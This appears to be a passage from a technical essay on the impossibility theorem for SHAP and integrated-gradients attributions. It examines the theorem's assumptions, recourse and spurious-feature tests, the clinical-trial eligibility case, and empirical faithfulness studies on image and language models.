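The theorem applies to IG even if IG behaves differently on less regular functions. The proof evaluates the method only on additive, piecewise linear models, where the IG scores follow the formula $f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\,f_j(X_j)$. To escape the theorem, any method has to give scores that differ from this formula on additive models, as the gradient does.

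A method therefore does not escape the theorem just by lacking completeness. Ranking the features by their SHAP scores, or keeping only the top ten, gives results that are neither complete nor linear. The bound still applies, because it covers tests that process the scores in any way, including by sorting them.

In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train scores that rank the internal components of a language model. The ranking determines which components to keep when the rest take their values from a different input, and the training minimises the damage over every number of components kept. They argue that the theorem does not apply to their method, for two reasons. The first is that adding a constant to all the scores leaves the ranking unchanged, so neither completeness nor linearity constrains it. This is also true of a ranking of SHAP scores, so the argument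 would wrongly exempt SHAP rankings too. The second reason, which they call "much more substantive", is that the method directly optimises a loss that the practitioner defines. However, they also prove that after a single step of plain gradient descent the expected scores are those of a version of IG, so whatever the method gains over IG comes from the training after that step.

### Linearity is two rules

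The linearity that Bilodeau and colleagues assume follows from two more familiar rules: the score for a sum of models is the sum of the scores, and a feature the model ignores scores zero. In an additive model, the rule for sums splits the score of feature $j$ into its scores in the separate parts:

$$\phi_j(f) = \phi_j(f_1) + \dots + \phi_j(f_p).$$

The part $f_i$ ignores feature $j$ unless $i = j$, so only $f_j$ contributes to feature $j$'s score, and $\phi_j(f) = \phi_j(f_j)$. In the model $f_j$ alone, every other feature scores zero, so by completeness feature $j$'s score equals the whole difference in $f_j$'s output from the baseline, which depends on no other feature.

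The theorem needs the rule about ignored features. Consider a method that gives every feature except the last its gradient, and gives the last feature whatever score makes the total complete. This method also obeys the rule for sums, since gradients and differences from the baseline both add. It reveals the local slope of every feature but the last, and it escapes the theorem because the last feature can get a large score in a model that never uses it. The method would be a poor way to explain a real decision, but it shows that completeness and additivity together don't rule out local information. When the model has only one feature, completeness alone fixes the score, and linearity isn't needed.

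Some later writers misstate this point. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in the introduction to *The Attribution Impossibility*, write that Bilodeau and colleagues prove that completeness and linearity "cannot coexist". SHAP has both properties, and so does IG under the condition above. Bilodeau and colleagues assume a method with both properties and show what a user cannot infer from its scores.

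Some of these properties conflict. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that scores cannot add up to the raw output $f(x)$, with no baseline subtracted, if ignored features must score zero. A model that always outputs 5 ignores all its features, so its scores add up to 0, not 5. The same paper proves that completeness conflicts with a local version of the zero rule, under which a feature scores zero if the model ignores it within a distance $\delta$ of $x$. If a model outputs 0 around the baseline and 1 everywhere near $x$, the local rule makes every score zero, but completeness makes the scores add up to 1. So no complete method can support the second reading of these scores for all models, that is, that a zero means the feature doesn't matter here and a non-zero score means it does.

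### Knowing the prediction as well

The test in the theorem receives only the scores. Real users also see the prediction $f(x)$, and the usual plots of SHAP scores show the baseline average beside it.

Knowing the prediction helps only if the two candidate behaviours give different outputs at $x$. If $g_0(x_j) = 0.2$ and $g_1(x_j) = 0.7$, the prediction alone tells the user which behaviour the model has. But a customer asking about a pay rise wants to know which way her current result would move, so the two behaviours she is comparing agree at $x$. In the worked example, both models output $0.1$. The baseline average can't separate them either, because by completeness it equals the prediction minus the sum of the scores. A plot showing the prediction, the average and every score would be identical for the rising model and the falling one. To tell them apart, the user needs another fact about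 the model, such as its output at a second income.

### The worst case and the usual case

Perhaps the most natural objection to the theorem is that nobody trains a model to make SHAP fail, and a network fitted to real data may never resemble the worst-case model in the class.

Bilodeau and colleagues argue that the counterexamples are not isolated cases, since uncountably many ordinary functions would serve. This is true, but it doesn't show that counterexamples are typical. There are also uncountably many linear functions, and the scores are reliable for those.

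A better argument is that a score can have a misleading sign without fine tuning, although an exact tie between a rising and a falling model does need it. The worked example included a model that falls near the input and scores $1$. Every model whose output stays within $0.1$ of that one has a score above $0.8$ and a lower output at $0.3$ than at $0.1$. Someone who reads the positive score as "raising the feature helps" is wrong about all of them.

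Bilodeau and colleagues concede that training may give models structure that makes the scores more helpful. The worst case is the right standard when somebody else chooses the model and has an interest in how the explanation looks, as a lender under investigation would. It may well be too strict for a researcher studying her own network, but she would still have to find out how often the usual interpretation of the scores fails on networks like hers.

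### Conditional SHAP

The theorem covers marginal SHAP, the simpler form that common software computes. The conditional form, which Lundberg and Lee originally defined, uses a different average:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

Conditional SHAP is complete and obeys the rule for sums, but it can assign a nonzero score to a feature that the model ignores. It therefore lacks the paper's version of linearity, and Bilodeau and colleagues left it to future work.

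If the features are independent, the present ones carry no information about the absent ones, so the two forms are the same and the theorem applies. It could fail to apply only when features are correlated.

With two correlated features, a short calculation suggests that they don't. For an additive model, the two conditional scores satisfy

$$\phi_1 + \phi_2 = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\,f(X),$$

$$\phi_1 - \phi_2 = \Big(f_1(x_1) - \mathbb{E}[f_1(X_1) \mid X_2 = x_2]\Big) - \Big(f_2(x_2) - \mathbb{E}[f_2(X_2) \mid X_1 = x_1]\Big).$$

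Let $f_1$ have any local behaviour, and let $f_2(x_2) = 0$, so that the output follows $f_1$ when only feature 1 changes. The other values of $f_2$ affect the scores through two averages, one over all values of feature 2 and one over the values that occur with $x_1$. Because the features are correlated, these averages weight the values of $f_2$ differently, so one can choose $f_2$ to give each average any value. Both scores can then take any values, whether $f_1$ rises or falls. The argument fails in degenerate cases, for instance if $x_1$ determines the value of feature 2.

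No general proof for any number of correlated features seems to have appeared since. Caraker and colleagues have a theorem about conditional SHAP, but it concerns whether the ranking of correlated features stays the same after retraining.

It is doubtful that conditional SHAP was ever suited to the local question. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes a continuing debate about when to use each form. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) argues for the conditional form when the question is which features carry information about the prediction in data like the training data, rather than what happens when someone intervenes on a feature. A pay rise with everything else held fixed is such an intervention. The conditional form is also harder to compute. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*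 (2022) explains that the training data do not directly supply the conditional distributions, so software has to approximate them, for example by averaging over similar cases or training a separate generative model.

### What the scores get right

For additive models, complete and linear scores instead measure exactly how much more favourably the model treats this customer's income than the baseline incomes on average.

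When the baseline is a single reference input $x'$, the score in an additive model is also a true counterfactual. It equals $f_j(x_j) - f_j(x'_j)$, the amount the output would drop if her income moved to the reference value and nothing else changed. Because that move may be large, the score is a poor guide to the effect of a rise of 3,000. The counterfactual reading also fails when features interact. For the product $x_1 x_2$ at $(2,3)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, SHAP and IG both give $x_1$ a score of 3, but resetting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 6.

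Even when the model is not additive, scores computed against a single reference input can also show whether the output rises or falls as feature $j$ increases, provided the user already knows that it moves in only one direction, whatever the other features are. Every change that SHAP averages then has the same sign, and so does every slope that IG adds up. A positive score means that the output never falls as the feature increases if $x_j$ is above the reference value, and that it never rises if $x_j$ is below. This fails with a spread-out baseline, as it did in the worked example, because some baseline values lie above $x_j$ and some below, so the effects can cancel. Even with a single reference input, a positive score does not show that increasing the feature further would raise the output. If the bank's model levels off at an income of 38,000, the customer earning 40,000 still gets a positive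 score for income against a reference of 20,000, but her pay rise does not change the output.

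## What follows for recourse, spurious features and small changes?

Bilodeau and colleagues formally define the tasks of recourse (for example, working out what a pay rise would do for a customer) and detecting spurious features (for example, a watermark that a hospital suspects its X-ray model relies on). Their Corollary 3.9 extends the main theorem to both tasks, showing that a test that uses complete and linear scores has no better guarantee than random guessing.

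Both tasks concern the curve that the output follows as feature $j$ moves through the neighbourhood while the other features stay fixed:

$$g(t) = f(x_1,\dots,x_{j-1},\,t,\,x_{j+1},\dots,x_p), \qquad |t - x_j| \le \delta.$$

### Recourse

For recourse, Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether the output is higher on average above the feature's current value than below it. The quantity to look at is

$$R = \frac{1}{\delta}\int_{x_j}^{x_j+\delta} g(t)\,dt \;-\; \frac{1}{\delta}\int_{x_j-\delta}^{x_j} g(t)\,dt.$$

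For the customer earning 40,000 and $\delta = 5{,}000$, $R$ is the model's average output at incomes between 40,000 and 45,000 minus its average output between 35,000 and 40,000. The alternative hypothesis is that $R$ is positive, and the null hypothesis is that it is not. If the curve is a straight line with slope $w$, the two averages are $g(x_j) + w\delta/2$ and $g(x_j) - w\delta/2$, so $R = w\delta$.

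To derive the corollary, pick one falling line and one rising line with the same output $c$ at the input:

$$g_0(t) = c - w(t - x_j), \qquad g_1(t) = c + w(t - x_j), \qquad w > 0.$$

$R$ is $-w\delta$ for $g_0$ and $w\delta$ for $g_1$, so one model has $R \le 0$ and the other has $R > 0$. Both are piecewise linear, so the main theorem applies to this pair and gives $\text{Spec} \le 1 - \text{Sens}$. The recourse task also covers every other model with $R \le 0$ or $R > 0$, but adding models cannot improve the worst case, so the bound still holds.

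The same lines show that asking only about large effects doesn't help. Suppose the user wants to distinguish models with $R \ge m$ from models with $R \le -m$, and doesn't care about models in between. Setting $w = m/\delta$ puts the two lines on those margins, and the bound is the same for any $m$.

$R$ is not quite what a customer needs, though. If the model's output rises with income up to 40,000 and is flat from there on, $R$ is positive because incomes below hers give lower outputs, but a pay rise would not increase the model's output for her. One could replace $R$ with the change she asked about, $g(43{,}000) - g(40{,}000)$. The corollary still holds, because that change is positive for the rising line and negative for the falling one.

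### Spurious features

The paper's formal definition of the spurious-feature task is flawed. It is based on the level of the model's output within the neighbourhood, and the alternative in the paper's example is a constant function. But a model that outputs 0.7 regardless of the watermark does not depend on the watermark, however far 0.7 is from zero. Comparing two constants at different levels would also make the task too easy, since the prediction alone would distinguish them.

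In a short summary of the paper, Bilodeau and colleagues put the task in a better way: is the model constant in the feature near $x$, or does it vary significantly? That is a question about change, which one can measure by

$$C = \max_{|t - x_j| \le \delta} \big|\,g(t) - g(x_j)\,\big|.$$

The null hypothesis is $C = 0$, and the alternative is $C \ge \varepsilon$ for some amount $\varepsilon$ that the user cares about. For the two behaviours, take a constant and a ramp:

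$$g_0(t) = c, \qquad g_1(t) = c + \varepsilon\,\frac{t - x_j}{\delta}.$$

The ramp goes from $c - \varepsilon$ at the left end of the neighbourhood to $c + \varepsilon$ at the right end, so $C = \varepsilon$. Both functions output $c$ at the input, so the prediction no longer gives the answer away. They are piecewise linear, and the main theorem gives the bound as it did for recourse. (Trained networks are hardly ever exactly constant, so a user may prefer a null hypothesis that tolerates some small change below $\varepsilon$. That only adds models to the null, and the bound still holds.)

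The earlier one-feature example contains such a pair. The flat model and the rising model in the first row of its table both have a score of zero, but the rising model's output changes by $0.2$ on either side of the input.

In practice, people usually treat a feature as irrelevant if its score is smaller than some threshold $\tau$ and as relevant otherwise. This rule fails for every choice of $\tau$. By Theorem 3.4, there is a model that is flat near the input but gives the feature a score above $\tau$, so the rule wrongly calls the feature relevant. There is also a ramp that gives the feature a score of zero, so the rule wrongly calls it irrelevant. The rule's worst-case specificity and sensitivity are therefore both zero. Raising the threshold gives an auditor no guarantee against false alarms or against missing a feature that matters.

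### Eligibility criteria in clinical trials

Medical researchers have already read near-zero scores as "no effect". Cancer trials admit only patients who meet many eligibility criteria, such as limits on laboratory values or earlier treatments. Strict criteria slow recruitment and exclude people who might benefit. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Liu, Rizzo and colleagues introduced Trial Pathfinder, a program that uses the records of patients treated outside trials to estimate which criteria a trial could drop. According to *Content Summaries of Selected Best Papers for the IMIA Yearbook 2022* (2022), they used records from 61,094 patients with advanced non-small cell lung cancer.

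The program imitates a finished trial. It takes the patients who received either of the two treatments, keeps those who meet a set $S$ of criteria, and computes the hazard ratio $HR(S)$, which is the death rate under the new treatment divided by the rate under the old one. A ratio below 1 favours the new treatment. The program then computes a Shapley value for each criterion, treating the criteria as features and the hazard ratio as the prediction. This value is the average change in the hazard ratio when the criterion is added to a set of others. Liu and colleagues took a Shapley value close to zero to mean that the criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, and Bilodeau and colleagues quote this as an example of the inference that their theorem calls into question.

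Strictly speaking, the theorem does not cover the study, because it concerns features that are continuous or take many values, while a trial either applies a criterion or doesn't. The proof hides a model's behaviour by changing how the model treats values of the feature outside the neighbourhood. A criterion has only the values "on" and "off", and "off" is already the baseline, so no other values are left to change. If each criterion shifted the hazard ratio by the same amount whatever the others were, its Shapley value would equal that amount, and zero would mean no effect.

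Interactions between criteria are what can make the reading fail. Here is an invented trial with two criteria, a kidney test and an age limit:

| Criteria applied | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 |
| Kidney test only | 0.90 |
| Age limit only | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.65 |

The kidney test raises the hazard ratio by 0.10 when it comes first and lowers it by 0.10 when it comes after the age limit, so its Shapley value is zero. The age limit lowers the ratio by 0.05 when it comes first and by 0.25 when it comes second, so its value is $-0.15$. Trial Pathfinder keeps the criteria with negative values, so it would keep the age limit and drop the kidney test. This would raise the hazard ratio from 0.65 to 0.75. Interactions this strong may be rare in real trials, but a Shapley value of zero doesn't rule them out.

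None of this shows that Liu and colleagues were wrong about lung cancer, because they also looked at the hazard ratio under the relaxed criteria, which is better evidence than the Shapley values. *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design* reports that the relaxed criteria doubled the number of eligible patients and lowered the ratio by 0.05. (*The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment*, another review, gives the 0.05 as an increase. A decrease is more likely, since the program drops the criteria that push the ratio up.) This result directly measures the effect of dropping the criteria, at least among the patients in the database, and doesn't depend on the Shapley values.

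Later users of the method still interpret Shapley values this way, but they also still check the results directly. *Evaluating the robustness of an AI pathfinder application on eligibility criteria* applies a revised version to nine trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and again takes a value close to zero to suggest no significant effect. It requires a criterion to exclude at least 5% of patients before recommending its removal, and it repeats the calculation on 1,000 resampled datasets to see how much each Shapley value varies. With one of its two databases, the hazard ratio for progression or death fell in eight of the nine trials after the program relaxed the criteria, and in the ninth the program dropped no criteria. The average change was 0.12.

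That is only somewhat reassuring, because the same patients were used to choose the criteria and to check the result. The samples were also small. For one trial the ratio went from 1.22 to 0.91 as the number of patients rose from 113 to 282, but the confidence intervals, 0.63 to 2.37 and 0.62 to 1.36, overlap almost entirely. The two databases sometimes led to different decisions about the same criterion in the same trial. This statistical uncertainty adds to the problem with interactions.

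Makgoeng, Gamalo and colleagues (2026), in *Data-driven trial design*, applied the method to asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), where the direct check was more informative. They emulated two trials of the drug dupilumab and measured the ratio of yearly flare-ups between treated and untreated patients, where a lower ratio again favours the drug. For COPD, the program kept 9 of 29 criteria, the number of eligible patients rose from 4,333 to 118,739, and the ratio fell from 0.51 to 0.35. For asthma, it kept 10 of 21 criteria and the ratio fell from 0.48 to 0.43. The COPD figures in the paper's table don't match the abstract's claim that the estimates changed by less than 10%. The program dropped criteria with clearly positive values as well as those near zero, so the shift doesn't test the near-zero reading in isolation. The 0.35 also lies inside the wide interval of 0.24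 to 0.79 around the original 0.51. Still, only recomputing the ratio could show that the estimate had moved.

The myeloma study suggests investigating whether to loosen the thresholds of laboratory tests instead of removing the tests, for example by admitting patients with somewhat lower platelet counts. This question about trials does resemble the one in the theorem. The Shapley value compares applying a test at its current threshold with not applying it at all, so it gives no information about thresholds in between.

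### Small changes and the gradient

The theorem fixes $\delta$ but allows it to be arbitrarily small, and the scores don't become reliable for small enough changes. Proposition 3.6 in the paper establishes that complete and linear methods stay no better than guessing however small the neighbourhood is. A smaller neighbourhood makes a model easier to disguise, because more of the baseline lies outside it. In the running example, the rising model needed a slope of $1.816$ beyond the neighbourhood to bring its score to zero when $\delta = 0.2$, but it needs a slope of only about $1.52$ when $\delta = 0.02$.

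By contrast, Proposition 3.5 states that the gradient supports a perfect test for differentiable models when the radius is small enough. The idea is right, since a differentiable function is approximately linear close to any point, but the proposition as stated is too strong. It uses one radius $\delta$ for every differentiable model, while the proof in the appendix shows only that each model has its own small enough radius.

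No single radius can serve them all. Take the spurious-feature task and any $\delta$, and compare a constant with the curve

$$g(t) = c + \varepsilon\left(\frac{t - x_j}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

Both have slope zero at the input, but the curve has risen by $\varepsilon$ at each end of the neighbourhood. The gradient can't separate them. For recourse, write $u = t - x_j$ and compare the line $g(t) = c + u$ with

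$$g(t) = c + u - \frac{4u^3}{\delta^2}.$$

Both have slope $1$ at the input, but the line has $R = \delta$ and the curve has $R = -\delta$. If income is in thousands and $\delta$ is 5, the curve turns down soon after 41,000, and a pay rise of 3,000 lowers the customer's result by 1.32 even though the slope at 40,000 is $+1$. Over the class of all differentiable models, the gradient therefore has no better guarantee than SHAP at any fixed radius because, in both cases, two models with opposite answers can share the same scores.

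The appendix does support the claim that, for every model with a non-zero slope at the input, the slope gives the right direction within some radius. But a user who doesn't know the model's shape won't know how large that radius is.

The contrast returns if, for a fixed $\delta$, we allow only models whose curve $g$ is a straight line throughout the neighbourhood, with no restriction outside it. If the slope is $w$, then $R = w\delta$ and $C = |w|\delta$. The gradient for feature $j$ is $w$, so the rule "the output rises if $w > 0$" for recourse and the rule "the feature matters if $|w|\delta \ge \varepsilon$" for spurious features both have specificity and sensitivity 1.

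The restriction does not help SHAP or integrated gradients. The rising line, the falling line, the constant and the ramp in the corollary are all straight within the neighbourhood, and the construction that gives them equal scores bends the model only outside it. So the bound $\text{Spec} \le 1 - \text{Sens}$ holds for these methods over exactly the class of models on which the gradient is perfect. The repaired statement is stronger than the original in one way, because it compares the methods on the same models at the same radius.

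A ReLU network belongs to this class at almost every input if the radius is small enough, but how small depends on the network and the input. For models that curve gently, a weaker condition is enough. If the slope of $g$ changes by at most $K$ per unit within the neighbourhood, moving the feature by $d$ changes the output by $w d$, to within $K d^2/2$. Suppose the slope at 40,000 is 0.4 points per 1,000 and can't change by more than 0.1 for each further 1,000. Then a pay rise of 3,000 adds between 0.75 and 1.65 points. The gradient gives the right sign whenever $|w|$ exceeds $Kd/2$, which a user could check if she knew $K$. The SHAP score still wouldn't help her, because the models in the counterexample have no curvature in the neighbourhood.

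### Changes too large for the gradient

Bilodeau and colleagues describe the gradient as easy to compute but informative only very close to the input. This is a weakness because many of the changes people ask about are not small.

A lender's model might treat all incomes between 38,000 and 42,000 alike and add 10 points above that. The gradient at 40,000 is zero, so someone relying on it would tell a customer with that income that her income doesn't matter. A raise of 1,000 would indeed leave her score unchanged, but a raise of 3,000 would add 10 points. Models built from decision trees are made entirely of such steps, so their gradient is zero at almost every input and is useless for explaining them.

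The slope can also give the wrong direction for a larger change. The function $x(4-x)$ has output $3.99$ and slope $0.2$ at $x = 1.9$. Raising $x$ by $0.1$ increases the output to its peak of $4$, as the positive slope implies, but raising it by $0.5$ lowers the output to $3.84$. Here a user who knows how far she intends to move the feature would do better to evaluate the model at the new value.

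The change that matters for a watermark is usually the largest one, removing it completely. Let $z$ measure how strongly the watermark shows, and suppose that it adds $\min(1, z)$ to the model's output. At $z = 3$ the slope is zero, because the output stops rising at $z = 1$, but removing the watermark would lower the output by 1. If the baseline image is the same except that it lacks the watermark, SHAP and integrated gradients both give the watermark a score of 1, which is the right answer to the hospital's question.

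## Do the attributions of trained networks fail in the same way?

The impossibility theorem concerns the worst case in a class of models, so the scores could still be right for most models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by calculating how often the sign of a score misleads across a random family of simple models, and by training networks on eight datasets and comparing the scores with what the networks did when a feature changed. Other researchers have since made similar comparisons in larger image models and in language models.

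### Simple models chosen at random

The family consists of the one-feature models

$$f(x) = a x^n - x,$$

where the power $n \ge 2$ is fixed and the number $a$ varies from model to model, following a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The input is $x = 1$. This family is too small for the main theorem to apply. Proposition 3.10 in the paper states that if the baseline average of $X^n$ lies between $\tfrac12$ and $1$, the sign of a complete and linear score differs from the sign of the slope at $x = 1$ with a probability between 0.25 and 0.5.

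With only one feature, completeness fixes the score:

$$\phi = f(1) - \mathbb{E} f(X) = a\,(1 - \mathbb{E}X^n) - (1 - \mathbb{E}X).$$

If the baseline has mean zero, the last bracket equals 1, and the score is positive only when $a > 1/(1 - \mathbb{E}X^n)$, which is greater than 2. The slope is $na - 1$, which is positive when $a > 1/n$, and $1/n$ is at most $\tfrac12$. So for every $a$ between $\tfrac12$ and $2$, the output rises at $x = 1$ but the score is negative. A standard normal variable falls in that range with probability 0.286. The probability that the slope and the score have different signs is at most 0.5, because this can happen only when $a$ is positive.

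For example, let $n = 2$ and let the baseline be uniform between $-1.5$ and $1.5$, which has mean 0 and mean square 0.75. The score is then $0.25a - 1$. With $a = 2$, the slope is 3 but the score is $-0.5$. The signs disagree whenever $a$ lies between 0.5 and 4, which has probability 0.31. Since $a$ almost never exceeds 4, the score is negative for practically every model in the family. Its sign gives the right direction 69% of the time, the same as always answering "falling".

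The proof uses a baseline with mean zero. The proposition doesn't state this condition, but the result depends on it. If the baseline is the single value 0.8, the average of $X^2$ is 0.64, which is within the stated range, and the score is $0.36a - 0.2$. The score is positive when $a$ exceeds 0.56 and the slope is positive when $a$ exceeds 0.5, so their signs disagree for only about 2% of models. Mean zero is still a natural condition, because people often rescale features to have it.

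The proposition is also only about the sign. In the example with the uniform baseline, the score increases steadily with $a$, so a user who knew the family could work out $a$, and therefore the exact slope, from the score. She could always tell whether the model is rising by using a cut-off of $-0.875$ instead of zero. But with a rich model class, no cut-off works for every model, and experiments are needed to show how much that matters for networks people actually train.

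### Networks trained on eight datasets

Bilodeau and colleagues ran their experiments for the 2022 version of the paper, using eight datasets. Five were tables, covering the origin of wines, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in *E. coli* cells, and the age of abalone. Small ReLU networks trained on these reached test accuracies of 80% to 100% on the first four. The other three were the standard image sets MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Convolutional networks reached 99%, 90% and 80% on them, respectively. For each dataset, the researchers trained ten networks from different random seeds and computed attributions for the same 20 test inputs.

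To find the right answers, they ran the network on 20 copies of each input for each feature they examined. The copies differed only in that feature, which took evenly spaced values within 10% of its range on either side of the original. For recourse, the right answer was "rising" if the average output was higher for the half of the copies with larger values of the feature than for the other half. For spurious features, they measured the variance of the output over the copies and labelled the network "sensitive" to the feature if this variance was in the top fifth of those they had measured on 100 other inputs. They therefore labelled the network as not sensitive to a feature with a real but moderate effect.

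They called a feature "rising" if its score exceeded a threshold, and "sensitive" if the score's absolute value did. They tried 40 thresholds and plotted the results as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Suppose the output really rises with four out of ten features, and at some threshold they call three of those four and one of the other six "rising". This gives one point on the curve, with a true positive rate of 75% on the vertical axis and a false positive rate of 17% on the horizontal axis. Lowering the threshold means calling more features "rising", which raises both rates and traces out the curve. A perfect method's curve passes through the top left corner, and random guessing gives the diagonal. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen truly rising feature has a higher score than a randomly chosen feature that isn't, so it is 1 for a perfect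 method and 0.5 for guessing.

SHAP and integrated gradients (IG) were close to guessing in almost every plot. IG usually did worse with a baseline of zeros (the average of each feature in the rescaled tables) than with one that sets every feature to its minimum. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some tables. On images, every method was close to guessing.

The poor results for SHAP and IG agree with the theory, as Bilodeau and colleagues write, but the theorem did not predict them. The theorem is about worst cases, whereas the curves show frequencies over features and inputs, so curves near the top left corner would have been equally compatible with it.

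### How much of the failure comes from the decision rule?

Part of the result for tabular data would appear even if every network were linear. In a linear model, SHAP (like IG with a baseline of zeros) gives a rescaled feature the score $w_j x_j$, its weight times its difference from the average, so the sign of the score depends on whether the input is above or below average. When inputs fall on each side about equally often, the sign of the score is nearly unrelated to the sign of the weight, and the curve for recourse lies close to the diagonal.

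If the baseline is instead the feature's minimum, the score is $w_j$ times a distance that is never negative. The score therefore has the same sign as the weight at every input above the minimum, and the same rule is right there. The gradient is $w_j$ itself, so it also gives the right answer. A linear model would thus produce three of the reported patterns: SHAP does little better or worse than guessing, the minimum baseline does better than the zero baseline, and the gradient does better than both. This fits the suggestion by Bilodeau and colleagues that the networks they trained on tabular data may be quite simple.

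A more careful user could divide the score by $x_j$ and recover the weight of a linear model. So the curves for tables show only that comparing the scores with a threshold failed to extract the information, not that the scores lacked it. This is still a serious finding, because people commonly apply a threshold to the score, and a user who doesn't know that her network is linear has no justification for dividing.

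The image results are harder to interpret. The experiment treated each pixel as a feature and sampled ten pixels per image. Changing one pixel by a tenth of its range has very little effect on a network that recognises digits with 99% accuracy. When Bilodeau and colleagues tried neighbourhoods below 1% of the range, numerical rounding left the output unchanged. The gradient should usually get the direction right for changes this small, so its failure may mean that rounding errors also affected some of the answers it was scored against at 10%.

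The attributions for images were also rough. A picture has too many subsets of pixels for SHAP, so the software hid blocks of pixels instead, which blurs the differences between neighbouring pixels. Most pixels of an MNIST image are black, and IG with a black baseline gives them all a score of zero, like the pixels of the blackbird, so no threshold can separate them.

The paper plots the curves but doesn't report the areas under them or any other summary number. Twenty inputs with about ten features each give roughly 200 cases per network. Even if these cases were independent, the area under the curve for a method that guesses would have a standard error of about 0.04. The plots can rule out a method that is usually right on these tasks, but a weak and possibly useful signal would look much like guessing.

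### Removing part of an image or a text

No later study seems to have repeated this test on a large network, with small changes to one feature at a time. Researchers have mostly measured the effect of removing part of an input. That is a bigger change than the ones in the local counterfactual question, and it should suit SHAP and IG better because their scores compare the input with a baseline.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, tested 23 attribution methods on networks that classify ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. They divided each image into 16 patches, blanked out one patch at a time, and recorded how far the output for the correct category dropped. They then ranked the patches by this drop and by total attribution, and calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings match and 0 if they are unrelated.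 Before these tests, they trained each network further on images with random patches missing, because networks can behave oddly on such images. This hardly changed each network's accuracy on complete images.

Among the methods that work on any network, IG did best, but only with a baseline of random pixels. None of these methods exceeded a correlation of 0.25 on ResNet-50, a widely used image network. For an additive network, IG with a zero baseline would exactly match the drops that Hesse and colleagues measured, because they also blanked the patches with zeros. The low correlation is therefore evidence of interactions between parts of the image. BagNet-33, which was designed to be easier to explain, reached 0.797. Correlations were lower for deeper networks and tended to be lower for more accurate ones. Hesse and colleagues did not test SHAP.

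Interactions matter for text too. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) give the example of the review "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods with one score per word give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", but the praise comes from the two words together, so hiding "never" alone turns the review negative. Kang and colleagues hid 10,000 random sets of words or sentences in each text and measured how well explanations predicted the outputs of DistilBERT, a small text classifier, and Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about 3 billion parameters. On long texts, their method, which also scores combinations of words, predicted the outputs up to 20% better than methods with a single score per word or sentence.

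Hiding words also produces text unlike anything the model has seen. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, avoided this by having a second language model rewrite the words. They took the highest-scoring 10% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text and had the second model replace them to try to change the answer of the classifier, a version of Google's Gemma-2b. If the answer stayed the same, they tried the top 20%, and so on up to 50%. The better an attribution picks out the tokens that matter, the fewer the second model should need to replace. The table shows the average percentage of tokens replaced over 200 texts from each of three datasets: single sentences from film reviews (SST-2), full film reviews (IMDB) and news stories (AG-News).

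| Tokens chosen by | SST-2 | IMDB | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 33.5 | 29.1 | 42.9 |
| Erasing each token in turn | 35.5 | 32.7 | 42.0 |
| Gradient times input | 40.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 44.0 | 44.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.8 |
| Random choice | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.0 |

Neither KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP scores from a sample of subsets, nor IG did better than a random choice on any of the datasets. On film reviews, the gradient and erasure did clearly better. On news stories, no method differed much from chance. The IG result calls for some caution because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh approximated its integral with only five steps, while Bilodeau and colleagues used 20. With so few steps, the scores can be far from the exact ones.

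SHAP and IG do better in two other tests on language models. *Noiser* (2025) compares attribution methods on six models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. On the LongRA dataset, SHAP averaged 1.95 and IG 2.25 on the paper's faithfulness score, far above LIME (0.48) and attention weights (0.47). Occlusion, which hides tokens and records the change in output, averaged 3.01, and the paper's own method 5.07. Some of these figures are doubtful, because IG's values in the table are identical to four decimal places for the Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and so are occlusion's. That looks like a copying mistake.

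*DMDIntel* (2026) reports that masking the tokens with the highest IG scores greatly reduces a language model's accuracy on HateXplain, a dataset of hateful and harmless posts. IG succeeds there because it concentrates on a narrow set of openly toxic words, but it misses words that matter because of their context. A moderator could still use IG to find which slur triggered the classifier. That question is about the effect of removing a word completely, and the impossibility theorem does not rule out success on such questions.

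### Predicting which way the output moves

One of the five experiments in *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the customer's question. It uses a model that predicts a household's weekly electricity use from its use in the previous seven weeks, the time of year and the number of public holidays. For each of 60 weeks, the researchers changed the three features with the largest SHAP scores, for example by raising or lowering an earlier week's consumption by 25%. They gave two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the feature values and SHAP scores and asked them whether the prediction would go up, go down or stay within 5%.

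They were right 53.3% of the time. Lukassen and colleagues compare this with 33.3% for guessing among three answers, and conclude that SHAP scores already contain the direction of the change. But the prediction went up in 28 of the 60 weeks, so always answering "up" would have been right 46.7% of the time. With only 60 weeks, the remaining gap of seven points could easily be chance. The experiment also had no condition without SHAP scores, and a language model might guess without them that higher consumption last week means a higher forecast for this week. The experiment changed three features at once by large amounts, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any one score.

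SHAP and IG can also disagree about direction. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026) applies both to a model that detects signs of dementia in speech transcripts. For the 20 tokens with the highest IG scores, a version of SHAP that groups tokens gave the same direction as IG for 11. Each method may be correct relative to its own baseline. But someone who reads the sign as the effect of adding the word would draw opposite conclusions from the two methods for the other nine tokens, and at least one conclusion in each pair must be wrong.

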